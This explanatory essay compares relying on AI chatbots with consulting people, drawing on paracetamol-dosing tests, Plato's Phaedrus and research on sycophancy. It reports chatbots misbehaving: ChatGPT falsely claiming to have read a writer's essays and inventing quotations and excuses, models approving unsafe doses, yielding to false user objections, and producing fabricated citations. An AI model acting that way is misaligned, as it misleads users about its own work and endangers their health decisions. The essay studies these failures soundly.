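# Relying on AI chatbots instead of people: dialogue, correction, accountability and checking

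## What people ask chatbots, and what a conversation with a person provides

A chatbot is a program that converses by generating text with a large language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. Americans use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot most. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have asked chatbots many questions they would once have asked a colleague, a friend, a teacher or a professional, and they also read a good deal of text that no person wrote. How far this can replace talking to people depends on what people get from talking to one another, which includes more than information.

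### A question about paracetamol

Someone with a headache has taken 500 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), feels no better, and wonders whether to take another 500 mg. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this question, which came from the discussion site Reddit, in a test of language models. The person can read the leaflet, ask a pharmacist or ask a chatbot.

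The leaflet for Tylenol Extra Strength, an American brand of paracetamol, gives a limit of two 500 mg caplets every six hours and six caplets in 24 hours. The wording is the same for every buyer, and the reader has to apply it alone. A reader who has forgotten that the cold remedy they took at lunchtime also contained paracetamol will undercount their dose, and a leaflet can't point out the mistake.

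A pharmacist would probably begin by asking when the first tablet was taken. Kousar and colleagues classed the question as unanswerable as it stands, because nobody can check the interval without the time of the last dose. British pharmacy staff learn a set of questions, which the trade publication TM Magazine lists: who the medicine is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what the customer has already tried, and what other medicines the customer takes. The answer to the last one can change the advice. *"What should I take for a headache?"* is clearly worded, but *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) points out that a person on an anticoagulant (a drug against blood clots) needs a different answer from a person who takes nothing else. The pharmacist may already know a regular customer's other medicines from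 the pharmacy's records.

Besides giving information, a person may ask questions back. A pharmacist can tell a customer that their plan rests on a mistake, and the customer can object and make the pharmacist reconsider. People also show doubt. A pharmacist who hesitates, looks something up or sends the customer to a doctor shows the customer how far to rely on the answer. Other people know the pharmacy's record too. Neighbours have dealt with it for years, and the General Pharmaceutical Council, the regulator for Great Britain, publishes its inspection reports online, as Healthwatch Bedford Borough's *What can you expect when visiting a pharmacy* (2019) explains to patients. The pharmacist is also responsible for the answer. Under the Council's rules, every pharmacist and pharmacy technician is accountable for meeting nine professional standards, including speaking up when things go wrong.

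All this describes how the regulator and the trainers want the job done. A hurried assistant may hand over the box without asking any questions, and a friend who gives advice about paracetamol has no regulator. A conversation with a person can provide the five things, but different people provide them in very different amounts.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

When a user types the same question into a chatbot, the program passes it to the language model together with the earlier turns of the conversation and some instructions from the company that runs the service. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The program picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from training.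 Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a huge body of text well, then adjust them further using examples and ratings of good answers, which is why the output reads as a reply and not as the next post in a Reddit thread. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before the answer. Nothing in this procedure requires looking up the dose. With web search, the program sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The answer can then follow the actual label, provided that the search found the right label and the model applies it properly. Stored memory works similarly. The program keeps notes or passages from earlier conversations and adds them to the input, so a user who mentioned an anticoagulant in March may get an answer in June that takes it into account. Neither search nor memory changes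 the model itself.

Chatbots often misapply a rule even when it is in their input. Kousar and colleagues put 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models. Two annotators had sorted the questions into yes, no and ambiguous, using the limits on the product labels. The models picked the right category for between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. One model, GPT-4o-mini, approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but missed that each dose was double the single-dose limit. When the researchers added a sheet of dosing facts to the input, which is roughly what a successful web search does, all eight models became more accurate overall, but six got worse at recognising when a question was missing information.

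GPT-5.6-terra, also from OpenAI, recognised 78.6% of the ambiguous questions, against 9.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but its overall accuracy was only 54.8%. It approved 14.9% of the forbidden doses and correctly refused 48.2%. For most of the rest it answered that information was missing, which the test counts as an error. In a conversation this might be harmless, because the chatbot could then ask for the information, but the test allowed no follow-up. Most of the eight models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no pharmacists took the same test. The results therefore show the errors models make on isolated questions, but not whether a chatbot does worse than a pharmacist.

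Other evidence suggests that it matters a great deal when chatbots don't ask follow-up questions. When researchers at Oxford typed complete medical scenarios into chatbots, the chatbots named the right condition 94% of the time, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Members of the public who acted out scenarios left out details. One described severe stomach pains without saying enough about where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion as a possible cause when the correct answer was gallstones. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reviews controlled studies of this design and reports that performance fell by more than half, to the level of people who had no model to help them. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford study, said that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots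 should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Nothing about the technology prevents this, and companies are working on it.

Chatbots can also have a fact about a user and fail to use it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the answers for safety and classified about one conversation in five as high-risk. When given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about one in four of the seemingly safe conversations as unsafe for that person. For example, advice to fast or lift heavy weights is fine for a healthy adult but may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. The exact shares call for some caution because no clinician scored the answers, each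 conversation took the score of its worst message, and the volunteers were paid workers from a crowdsourcing site. Still, users' histories often contained facts that would have changed the advice.

### What a chatbot might substitute for

Consulting a chatbot is different from reading text that a model wrote. A person who types the dosage question into a search engine may read an AI summary above the results, and a person at work may receive an email that a colleague had ChatGPT draft. Both are readers, much like someone reading a leaflet, although the email's sender can explain it. A person who consults a chatbot asks it a question and can add details, object and ask for reasons. The chatbot therefore at least outwardly resembles an interlocutor, someone in a conversation who can answer, ask questions and object.

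"Substitute" is ambiguous too, because a chatbot could match a pharmacist in three ways. It might give the same information, such as the right dose at the right interval, which researchers can test by comparing answers. It might offer the same correction, so that the same mistakes get caught, whether they are in the user's question or the chatbot's own reply. Researchers can test that only with a real back-and-forth. Or it might have the same standing as a person whom others can hold to their word. A pharmacist is accountable, meaning that others can demand reasons for what they have said and can blame or sanction them for it. A chatbot that never got a dose wrong would still have no professional registration to lose. Its maker might accept liability, or a pharmacist might sign off its answers, but then the maker or the pharmacist would have the standing.

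It is easy to confuse these senses when arguing about whether chatbots can replace people, and to use evidence about information to support a conclusion about standing. The difference matters more for some questions than for others. A healthy adult who wants to know how long to wait between two tablets may well need only the information.

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, and also learning something by being told it. A customer who is told by a pharmacist that another tablet at four o'clock is fine takes the pharmacist's word for it rather than working it out. It is disputed whether a chatbot can give testimony, since on some views testimony needs a speaker who vouches for what they say.

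Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it. Trusting a source means expecting it to be right and, if it is a person, usually also expecting them to care about being right. Either can occur without the other. When every pharmacy is shut at midnight, someone may follow a chatbot's advice despite real misgivings, while someone else who thinks highly of chatbots may still wait to ask the pharmacist in the morning.

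Calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how often it is right. A user who expects nine in ten dosing answers to be correct, when only six in ten are, has badly calibrated trust and will probably accept wrong answers, which is called overreliance. Too little trust leads to underreliance, which is rejecting answers that are right. A source's confidence in itself can also be well or badly calibrated, including the doubt a pharmacist shows by hesitating. Kousar and colleagues had their models state a confidence from 1 to 10 with each answer, and the average was only modestly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so a user could have learned little from the scores about which answers to doubt.

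### How many people use chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 49% said they use chatbots and 24% said they do so daily. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, though Pew worded the question differently then. In the 2026 survey, 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

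Reading AI text is even more common. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 77% came across such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. People who come across a summary don't necessarily read it, and Eddy notes that some of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more.

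Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the full record of the February questions and answers, has the uses both as a share of all adults and as a share of chatbot users:

| Use | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
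| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

People also ask one another about many of these things, but the table cannot show whether they now do so less. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises an analysis of more than a million conversations, reports that 49% of messages were requests for advice or information and 40% were requests to perform a task, such as drafting a text. Other people then read some of these AI-written drafts.

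People use chatbots for health information for mixed reasons. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% of whom had used a chatbot for at least one of eight specific health-related reasons. Of all adults, 28% wanted information quickly, 22% wanted it at little or no cost, and 18% had a topic they were uncomfortable talking about. That last group was presumably drawn by the absence of a person. In addition, 22% wanted to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, a use that adds to a conversation with a professional and need not replace one.

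Often no professional is available when people turn to a chatbot. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. For many people asking at those hours, the realistic alternative was a leaflet, a search engine or waiting until morning.

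People who don't use chatbots have doubts about accuracy, but these are not their main reason. Among the 2,502 non-users in Pew's February survey, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy, which was a minor reason for another 30%. Users have doubts too. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That figure covers only what they took to be inaccurate, so it leaves out errors they didn't notice.

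## Plato's objection to writing and whether it applies to AI text

Around 370 BC, Plato complained that all writing gives a puzzled reader the same words however often they go back to it, as a medicine leaflet does. The complaint comes from *Phaedrus*, a dialogue between the philosopher Socrates and Phaedrus, a young admirer of speeches. Near the end, they discuss when writing is worth doing. Commentators on chatbots often quote the Egyptian story that opens this discussion, but the argument after it bears on chatbots more directly because it is about what happens when a reader asks a question.

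### The argument in Phaedrus

In the story, the god Theuth invents arithmetic, astronomy, dice and letters and presents them to Thamus, the king of Egypt. He recommends letters as a drug for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He says that people who rely on marks outside themselves will stop exercising their memory, so letters are good only for reminding. People will also read a great deal without a teacher and seem knowledgeable while remaining mostly ignorant, and he adds that they will be hard to get along with.

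Phaedrus protests that Socrates has made the story up. Socrates replies that people once listened to an oak or a rock, provided it told the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking. He then compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned. Written words seem intelligent, but a reader who wants to know more gets the same words again. A text also reaches both people who understand it and people who have no use for it, and it can't adapt to either. When someone attacks it unfairly, it can't defend itself and needs its "father", the author.

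Socrates has four complaints about writing: it gives readers a false appearance of wisdom, can't answer questions, reaches suitable and unsuitable readers alike, and can't defend itself without its author. He prefers conversation between someone who knows a subject and a suitable learner. He compares this teacher to a serious farmer, who sows his crop in proper ground and waits until the eighth month rather than using a pot where it would sprout within eight days. The words that a teacher plants in a learner through question and answer can defend themselves and give rise to further words in other minds. Someone with knowledge will still write, but for amusement and to store up reminders for old age.

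According to the introduction to a modern translation of the dialogue, Plato's objection rests on the view that knowledge exists only in a mind, and that its essential feature is that it can be endlessly re-expressed and reinterpreted in response to every challenge. A pharmacist who knows why paracetamol has a daily limit can explain the reason in different words, apply it to a customer with liver disease and say what would change if the tablets were smaller, whereas the leaflet can give only one fixed explanation.

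Plato made this objection in a written dialogue, and scholars dispute whether he exempted his own dialogues from it. Staehler, in *Theuth Versus Thamus*, reports that followers of Leo Strauss think the dialogues escape the criticism because they have the flexibility of speech, while the Tübingen School, a group of German interpreters, connects them with a teaching that Plato left unwritten. Under either view, Plato did not want people to give up writing. Ess (2026), in *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*, notes that people began citing the story as an example of moral panic only from about 2012. Ess thinks they misread it, and that Plato wanted people to understand the strengths and limits of both speech and writing and to use the two together.

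### An article that a model wrote

In August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury secretary for intervening in the bond market. Readers ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and one got a result of 100% AI. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* reports that Druckenmiller readily confirmed using AI, but denied that it had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

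Two of Plato's complaints about writing apply to this column as much as to any other. It can't answer a reader, and bond traders and schoolchildren get the same text. A reader could paste it into a chatbot and ask questions, but the chatbot's answers wouldn't commit Druckenmiller to anything.

Druckenmiller is willing to defend the column. "My name is on the piece," he told NOTUS. "It's my message." Near the end of *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a writer deserves the name of philosopher if he knows the truth about his subject and can support what he has written in discussion. This test doesn't require him to have chosen the words himself. Politicians and executives have long signed texts that others wrote for them, and Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, asks whether an AI column is any worse than a ghostwritten one. A ghostwriter at least talks with the client, who approves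 the final text. By his own account, Druckenmiller did something similar with a program. He could probably pass Socrates's test, since he has spent a career in the markets he was writing about. A student who hands in an AI essay on a book they haven't read would fail because they couldn't answer questions about it.

The complaint about false wisdom is stronger when applied to AI text. Thamus worried that readers would seem to know things they don't, and with a language model writers can too. Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked*, list what a writer may lose: the byline's claim "to have thought the thought", the analyst's claim to have read the filing, and the student's claim to have made the argument. Before language models, a coherent ten-page analysis of bond yields was fairly good evidence that somebody understood bond yields,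 even if the person who signed it had copied it. Socrates assumed this when he said that writing reminds someone who already knows the matter. An AI-written analysis may be entirely correct, but its fluency no longer shows that anyone understands the subject.

Guest columns written mostly by AI were still a small minority in 2026. For *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Semafor ran 310 guest submissions from one month at three leading American newspapers through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled 10 as at least 80% AI and found some AI text in another 40. Pangram's spokesperson says its false positive rate is 0.01%, though some writers complain that it has wrongly flagged their work.

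### A chatbot

Plato's objection that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to chatbots. Elay Shech, a philosopher at Auburn University who teaches ancient philosophy, argues in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation that users can question a language model, ask it for reasons and sources, and evaluate its arguments. He finds this much more like a Platonic dialogue than reading a text that can't reply. The philosopher Nigel Warburton had already argued that online chat made written communication interactive, and Shech thinks the point applies even more to language models. He encourages students to have a chatbot challenge their views and expose what they don't know. He also says this is no substitute for human interaction, and that Socratic conversation still has a place in the classroom.

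Much of this is right. A reader who doesn't understand the leaflet's "six caplets in 24 hours" can ask a chatbot whether the count starts at midnight and get a reply to that question. This is a large change for someone reading a difficult book alone. But a person can also use a chatbot as Thamus feared, by taking the first answer and repeating it to others. Socrates challenged his companions whether or not they asked, while Shech's students get something like a Socratic conversation because they ask to be challenged.

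Plato's complaint that writing addresses everyone alike also mostly fails against chatbots. Socrates wanted words to be suited to the listener and withheld from some people. A chatbot can explain the same dose differently to a nurse and a worried parent, and developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. This adaptation depends on what the user tells the chatbot, though. In *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, Schliesser (2026) reads the Egyptian story as being about government, since the king, not the inventor, decides whether an invention may circulate. After drafting this interpretation, he asked Google's AI what the story implied for language models and got the familiar warning about an illusion of wisdom. The answer came close to his own only when he asked specifically about governance. Many human readers would have given the familiar answer too. But a user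 who doesn't suspect there is another interpretation has no reason to ask the second question, whereas a good teacher might have raised it.

Plato's remaining complaint is that a text can't defend itself. A chatbot produces a defence whenever the user demands one, and the defence may be sound. If a user asks why paracetamol has a daily limit, the explanation is right or wrong whoever gives it, and the user can compare it with a textbook. The user can't make that comparison when asking what the chatbot itself has read or done. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT offered to pick the strongest, and when she asked how, it said it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the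 piece stunning without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it said it was reading every word and quoted lines that it said had stuck with it, but Guinzburg hadn't written them. ChatGPT then gave the plausible explanation that it could usually open articles on the website Medium but had trouble with those on Substack. It hadn't read the Medium articles either.

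This is one conversation with a system from early 2025, and a chatbot that can open web pages will often have read the essay. Guinzburg eventually exposed the failure by repeated questioning, which she could not have done with a book. But she had to know her own essays to notice the invented lines. The system's apology and explanation were also no more connected to what it had done than its original praise was. An author defending a text can usually report what they read and why they wrote what they did, even if they sometimes lie or misremember.

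Plato also distrusted some speech that could answer questions, particularly that of the sophists, travelling teachers who sold instruction in argument. He accused them of caring more for persuasion than for truth. Lvovsky, in *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*, points out that sophists also respond and adapt to their listeners, but under serious questioning they evade, contradict themselves or repeat what they said before. In Daily Philosophy's *The Chatbot*, a conversation between ChatGPT and a human author writing as Socrates, ChatGPT agreed that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. It soon said that zombies aren't intelligent because they lack consciousness, and when "Socrates" pointed out the conflict, it decided that intelligence needed some consciousness after all. This looks like sophistry, but the people Socrates questions in Plato's dialogues often contradict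 themselves too, and many of them are sincere. A single contradiction can't settle whether an answer is based on knowledge. That would require comparing the chatbot's answers to many questions with those of people who know the subject.

### Writing with no one behind it

Ekenberg (2024), in *Imitation, Representation, and the Eclipse of the Original*, thinks conversation with a chatbot is an illusion. He sees the chatbot as an extension of the technology of writing, "even blinder" than a written page. Its text has no author, or perhaps millions but no one in particular, because the machine averages what people have written. The simulated dialogue makes the lack of an identifiable author hard to notice.

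Ekenberg is right that no author stands behind the answer in the way Lysias stood behind his speech. His account of the machine is less convincing. He calls it no more flexible than a calculator and places its answers at the centre of the bell curves in its training data, but the later training on rated answers moves a chatbot away from the average of what people write. It is also not obvious that the words belong to the millions of people whose texts were used in the training. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a philosophical paper with an appendix on conversations with language models, reports that many of the more striking phrases the models produced did not turn up in a Google search at the time. The paper remarks that if the words aren't the model's own, it is unclear whose they are. This makes little difference to a user with a complaint, who couldn't put questions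 to millions of authors anyway.

Socrates's remark about the oak and the rock, that only the truth of the words matters, counts against his own complaint. By that standard, a true answer from a chatbot is as good as a true answer from a pharmacist. That holds for a listener who can tell whether the answer is true. Someone who already knows the dosing limits can use a chatbot as a reminder, which is how Socrates recommended using writing, and will catch a mistake. Someone who doesn't know them has to judge the source by who is speaking, how often they have been right and what happens to them if they are wrong. This reader benefits a good deal from an author who can be found and questioned, and the lack of one matters more as the answers sound more competent.

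### Derrida's reply

Some philosophers would reject the complaint about the absent author altogether. *Derrida on AI* (Coyne, 2024) summarises the traditional view that speech came first and writing is a secondary ability that depends on it. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida set out to overturn this ranking. In *Plato's Pharmacy* (1968), he starts from Theuth's description of letters as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for "drug" that means both remedy and poison. Derrida argues that no reader can limit the word to one meaning, and that writing is similarly ambiguous because it extends thought and can also displace it.

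Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, applies this to language models. He calls the traditional view logocentrism and traces it to Aristotle, for whom things cause experiences in the mind, spoken words stand for those experiences, and written words stand for spoken ones. A text then matters only as an expression of what its author had in mind. Critics who say that a chatbot strings words together without understanding them rely on this picture, Gunkel argues, and he attacks it at three points:

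- The author is a fairly recent figure. The French critic Roland Barthes dated it to the end of the Middle Ages, and the philosopher Michel Foucault treated it as a literary and legal device for settling who is speaking.
- Readers make the meaning of a text when they interpret it, and afterwards credit it to the author.
- Words get their meaning from their differences from other words. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary finds more words, and never the thing itself.

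If all this is true, a text from a language model has everything a human text has. Gunkel calls such texts "unauthorized" and concludes that the authority of any writing, human or machine, was always a social construction.

Derrida's argument is a good reply to the claim that chatbot answers are meaningless. The sentence "do not take more than six caplets in 24 hours" means the same whether a pharmacist or a model produced it. But that conclusion doesn't depend on Derrida. Stone and Stojnić argue that ordinary social conventions give chatbot sentences their meaning, without a mind or an intention behind them, and they call meaning "a low bar". A meaningful sentence can be false, and a chatbot's invented quotations mislead people because they mean something.

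Gunkel's reply is much weaker against the complaint that there is nobody to question. Showing that societies invented the author doesn't show that they can do without one. Societies also invented the register of pharmacists, and a customer who gets bad advice has good reason to value it. If the author exists to settle who is speaking, as Gunkel reports Foucault saying, then text without an author leaves that unsettled. Leaving interpretation to the reader also suits a poem better than a dosing instruction, because misinterpreting a dose could put the reader in hospital.

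Derrida exposes a weakness in Plato's preference for speech. TheCollector's *Plato's Pharmacy* quotes his observation that living speech achieves "maximum persuasiveness and control" while seeming to bend to its listeners. A speaker who is present can notice a listener's hesitation and use it to persuade them. A chatbot's ability to adapt creates the same danger, and experiments have found conversation more persuasive than a fixed message. A speaker's presence therefore guarantees little by itself. It helps when the listener can also question the speaker and hold them to their answers. Whether an answer counts as testimony without that is a separate dispute.

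### What made writing trustworthy

The usual objection to Plato is that writing turned out well. Robert Zaretsky, a historian at the University of Houston, discusses a version of it by the columnist Zeynep Tufekci in *Words, Words, Words*, published in The American Scholar. Tufekci argued that people adapted to writing despite Plato's fears and should look for ways to create with language models too. Zaretsky answers that she takes only the Egyptian story and leaves out the rest of the dialogue, where Plato's main point is that an unscripted conversation can bring up perspectives that neither party expected. The success of writing doesn't refute that point, which isn't about memory.

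Thamus seems too pessimistic about memory. People may well memorise less than they did, but even Ekenberg, despite his worries, describes written text as a collective memory on which complex institutions and advanced sciences rest. Thamus's warning about false wisdom has held up better. Schliesser gives the example of officials who govern from written reports. They know what is in the reports, but can easily forget that they don't know how accurate the reports are. They may remember only when a bridge that was reported to be sound has to be closed. Societies also surrounded writing with named authors, editors, citations and reviews, which supply some of what Plato found missing. Books have a good record partly because of these arrangements, so we can infer little from it about text that lacks them.

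A named author gives readers someone to question. AI text can have one if a person or an organisation adopts it as their own. This practice is older than ChatGPT. Alexander and Lichtenberg mention that the Associated Press automated its reports on company earnings in 2014 and went from covering about 300 companies a quarter to 4,400, all under the agency's name. Newspapers disagree about when adoption is enough. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, told NOTUS that he asks whether a contributor's argument is original and whether the contributor has the standing and credibility to make it. He is stricter with his own staff, who may not let AI draft a column, according to Talking Biz News' *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. The *Financial Times* bans AI from the writing process, and that same August it added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann,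 who had used AI to shorten his draft. A chatbot's answer carries the name of a product, and although the company behind it may take responsibility for the product in general, nobody there has read the answer.

Editors can catch errors in AI-written articles before publication, as they do in any others. But reporters who check AI-written copy have to look for errors they would never have made themselves. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an article that the American newspaper company McClatchy made with AI from its own reporters' work. The reporters reviewed it, as company policy required, but missed a mistake that the system had introduced. When someone noticed, the paper removed the line without a correction, apparently against its own policy. A chatbot's developer tests the system beforehand and may run automatic filters, but no editor reads a particular answer before the user does.

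Citations let readers check an author's evidence directly. Chatbots can provide them, and one that searches the web can link to the pages it used. But a language model can also produce a perfectly formatted reference to something that doesn't exist. Stone and Stojnić mention court cases and government reports that had problems because of invented references. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, recalls that Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book about AI contained fabricated quotations from real people, which came from his use of AI. Readers of AI text have to open a source to know that it exists, whereas a citation in a printed book once meant at least that someone had probably seen it.

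Plato faulted writing for giving every reader the same words, but reviews depend on this. A reviewer can find an error on page 40 of a book, and a reader elsewhere can check the same page. Critics can quote the book against its author years later. An AI-written article has the same advantage once it is published. A chatbot can answer questions, but its replies lack this advantage because it writes each one for one person, and the next person to ask may get different words or a different dose. Outsiders can still test the system in bulk, as Kousar and colleagues did for painkillers, to find its error rate. A pharmacist can also review a saved conversation and give a second opinion on that answer, but only if the user thinks to ask.

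Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its chatbot Claude would embed an invisible watermark in the text it generates. Dhawan reports that some observers praised this as a step towards transparency, while others feared that it would cast suspicion on people who use Claude only for editing or proofreading. Dhawan wants every article, manuscript and college essay to carry a note on where the ideas came from, what AI did and what thinking the human did. The games shop Steam already requires developers to disclose AI content, though Dhawan concedes that some evade the rule with vague statements. A watermark could help a reader recognise an AI-drafted column, but it would not show whether the author had read the column or could defend every sentence in it.

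## What happens when a user questions or corrects a chatbot

Unlike the writing Plato criticised, a chatbot responds when a user is confused or objects. How useful this is depends on whether the response clears up the misunderstanding and how long a correction lasts.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Clark and Brennan describe a recorded exchange between speakers they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asked, stumbling a little, whether Barbara and her husband had a car. Barbara said "have a car?" and answered no only after Alan said "yeah". They argue that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question when he finished saying it, but only once both speakers believed Barbara had understood.

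Clark and Brennan use "common ground" to mean what two people mutually know, believe and assume, and "grounding" to mean adding to it. Each contribution has two phases. One person says something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a fitting next remark. If the next remark doesn't fit, the first speaker can notice the misunderstanding and repair it. The two people move on when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. For example, a person taking down a book's identification number repeats "F six two" and waits for a yes, but few people would confirm gossip word for word.

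People in conversation also save effort jointly, because saying something rough and letting the other person ask is often less work than planning a perfect sentence. A customer who asks a pharmacist "can I take another one?" leaves out the time of the last dose, partly because the pharmacist will ask for it. The pharmacist may also check whether "another one" means a tablet or a full dose, and have the customer repeat the plan before leaving. People speak to chatbots in the same rough way, but this works only if the chatbot also asks questions.

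### What a correction changes

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a cold remedy contains no paracetamol, and the user replies that the box lists 500 mg per sachet. The program adds this reply to the earlier messages in the model's input, which makes the model much more likely to accept the correction. The correction then stays in the input and can affect every later answer in that conversation, unless the conversation grows so long that the program drops or condenses the early part.

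Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. If the model makes a mistake in three out of ten conversations, it will make it in about three out of ten new conversations the next morning, however many users have corrected it. Although people sometimes forget or refuse corrections, a pharmacist who was corrected on the same mistake would probably tell the next customer the right thing and might warn a colleague.

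A chatbot may reply to a correction with "Thank you, I'll remember that" because people often write this when they are corrected. The reply can mislead users, because a chatbot without a memory feature doesn't store the correction.

If the chatbot has a memory feature, it may save a note of the correction, but the note is used only in the same user's later conversations. If the user had misread the box, the note would contain the same mistake.

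Retraining can change the answer for every user. A developer may train a new version of the model on conversations and user ratings, but that version comes later, the developer chooses what to include, and one correction among millions of conversations may have no visible effect. Somebody also has to separate the right corrections from the wrong ones. A thumbs-up isn't enough for this, because it shows only that the user liked the answer.

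### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation starts with human raters. Developers show raters pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices with a score. They then adjust the chatbot's model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes sycophancy worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name of the procedure.)

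An invented example shows how training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a model's usual behaviour. A user states something false, and the model before this training agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters pick the agreeing reply in 73% of pairs. In the most common version of the reward model, the chance that raters prefer one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the replies' scores, so 73% corresponds to a difference of about 1. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. Agreement rises from 30% to 54% with β = 1, and to 76% with β = 2.

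A model that never agreed with the false claim would not start to, however much raters liked agreement, because the multiplication acts only on replies the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak pressure, sycophancy grows if replies that agree with false claims score higher on average than replies that correct them. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

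Approval can't be the whole explanation, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models, from five families, at different stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. When the user's message contained both a question and a wrong suggestion, even models fresh from their first training on raw text leaned towards the suggestion, and they leaned further if it came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. But when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the first-stage models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

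The second behaviour appeared before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, it was worst after the model was trained to imitate example replies, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage of training. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of each family's training was responsible. They also recorded only which letter the model chose in multiple-choice questions, so the results don't cover models that reason at length before they answer.

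### The same argument from a user and before a judge

A chatbot may be right to change its answer after an objection, because the objection may be correct. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) designed a test that separates the quality of an argument from where it appears in the conversation. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several versions of Llama, multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently, choosing them so that the tested model had been right on about half.

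They then presented the rival answer in several ways. In some conversations, the user replied to the model's answer with the rival answer, with or without its reasoning. In the judge condition, the model saw the question and both arguments in a single message and had to choose the more accurate one. The table gives the average share of cases in which the eight models adopted the rival answer.

| How the rival answer arrived | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
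|---|---|---|
| Side by side, model as judge | 31% | 56% |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User's reply, formal wording, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

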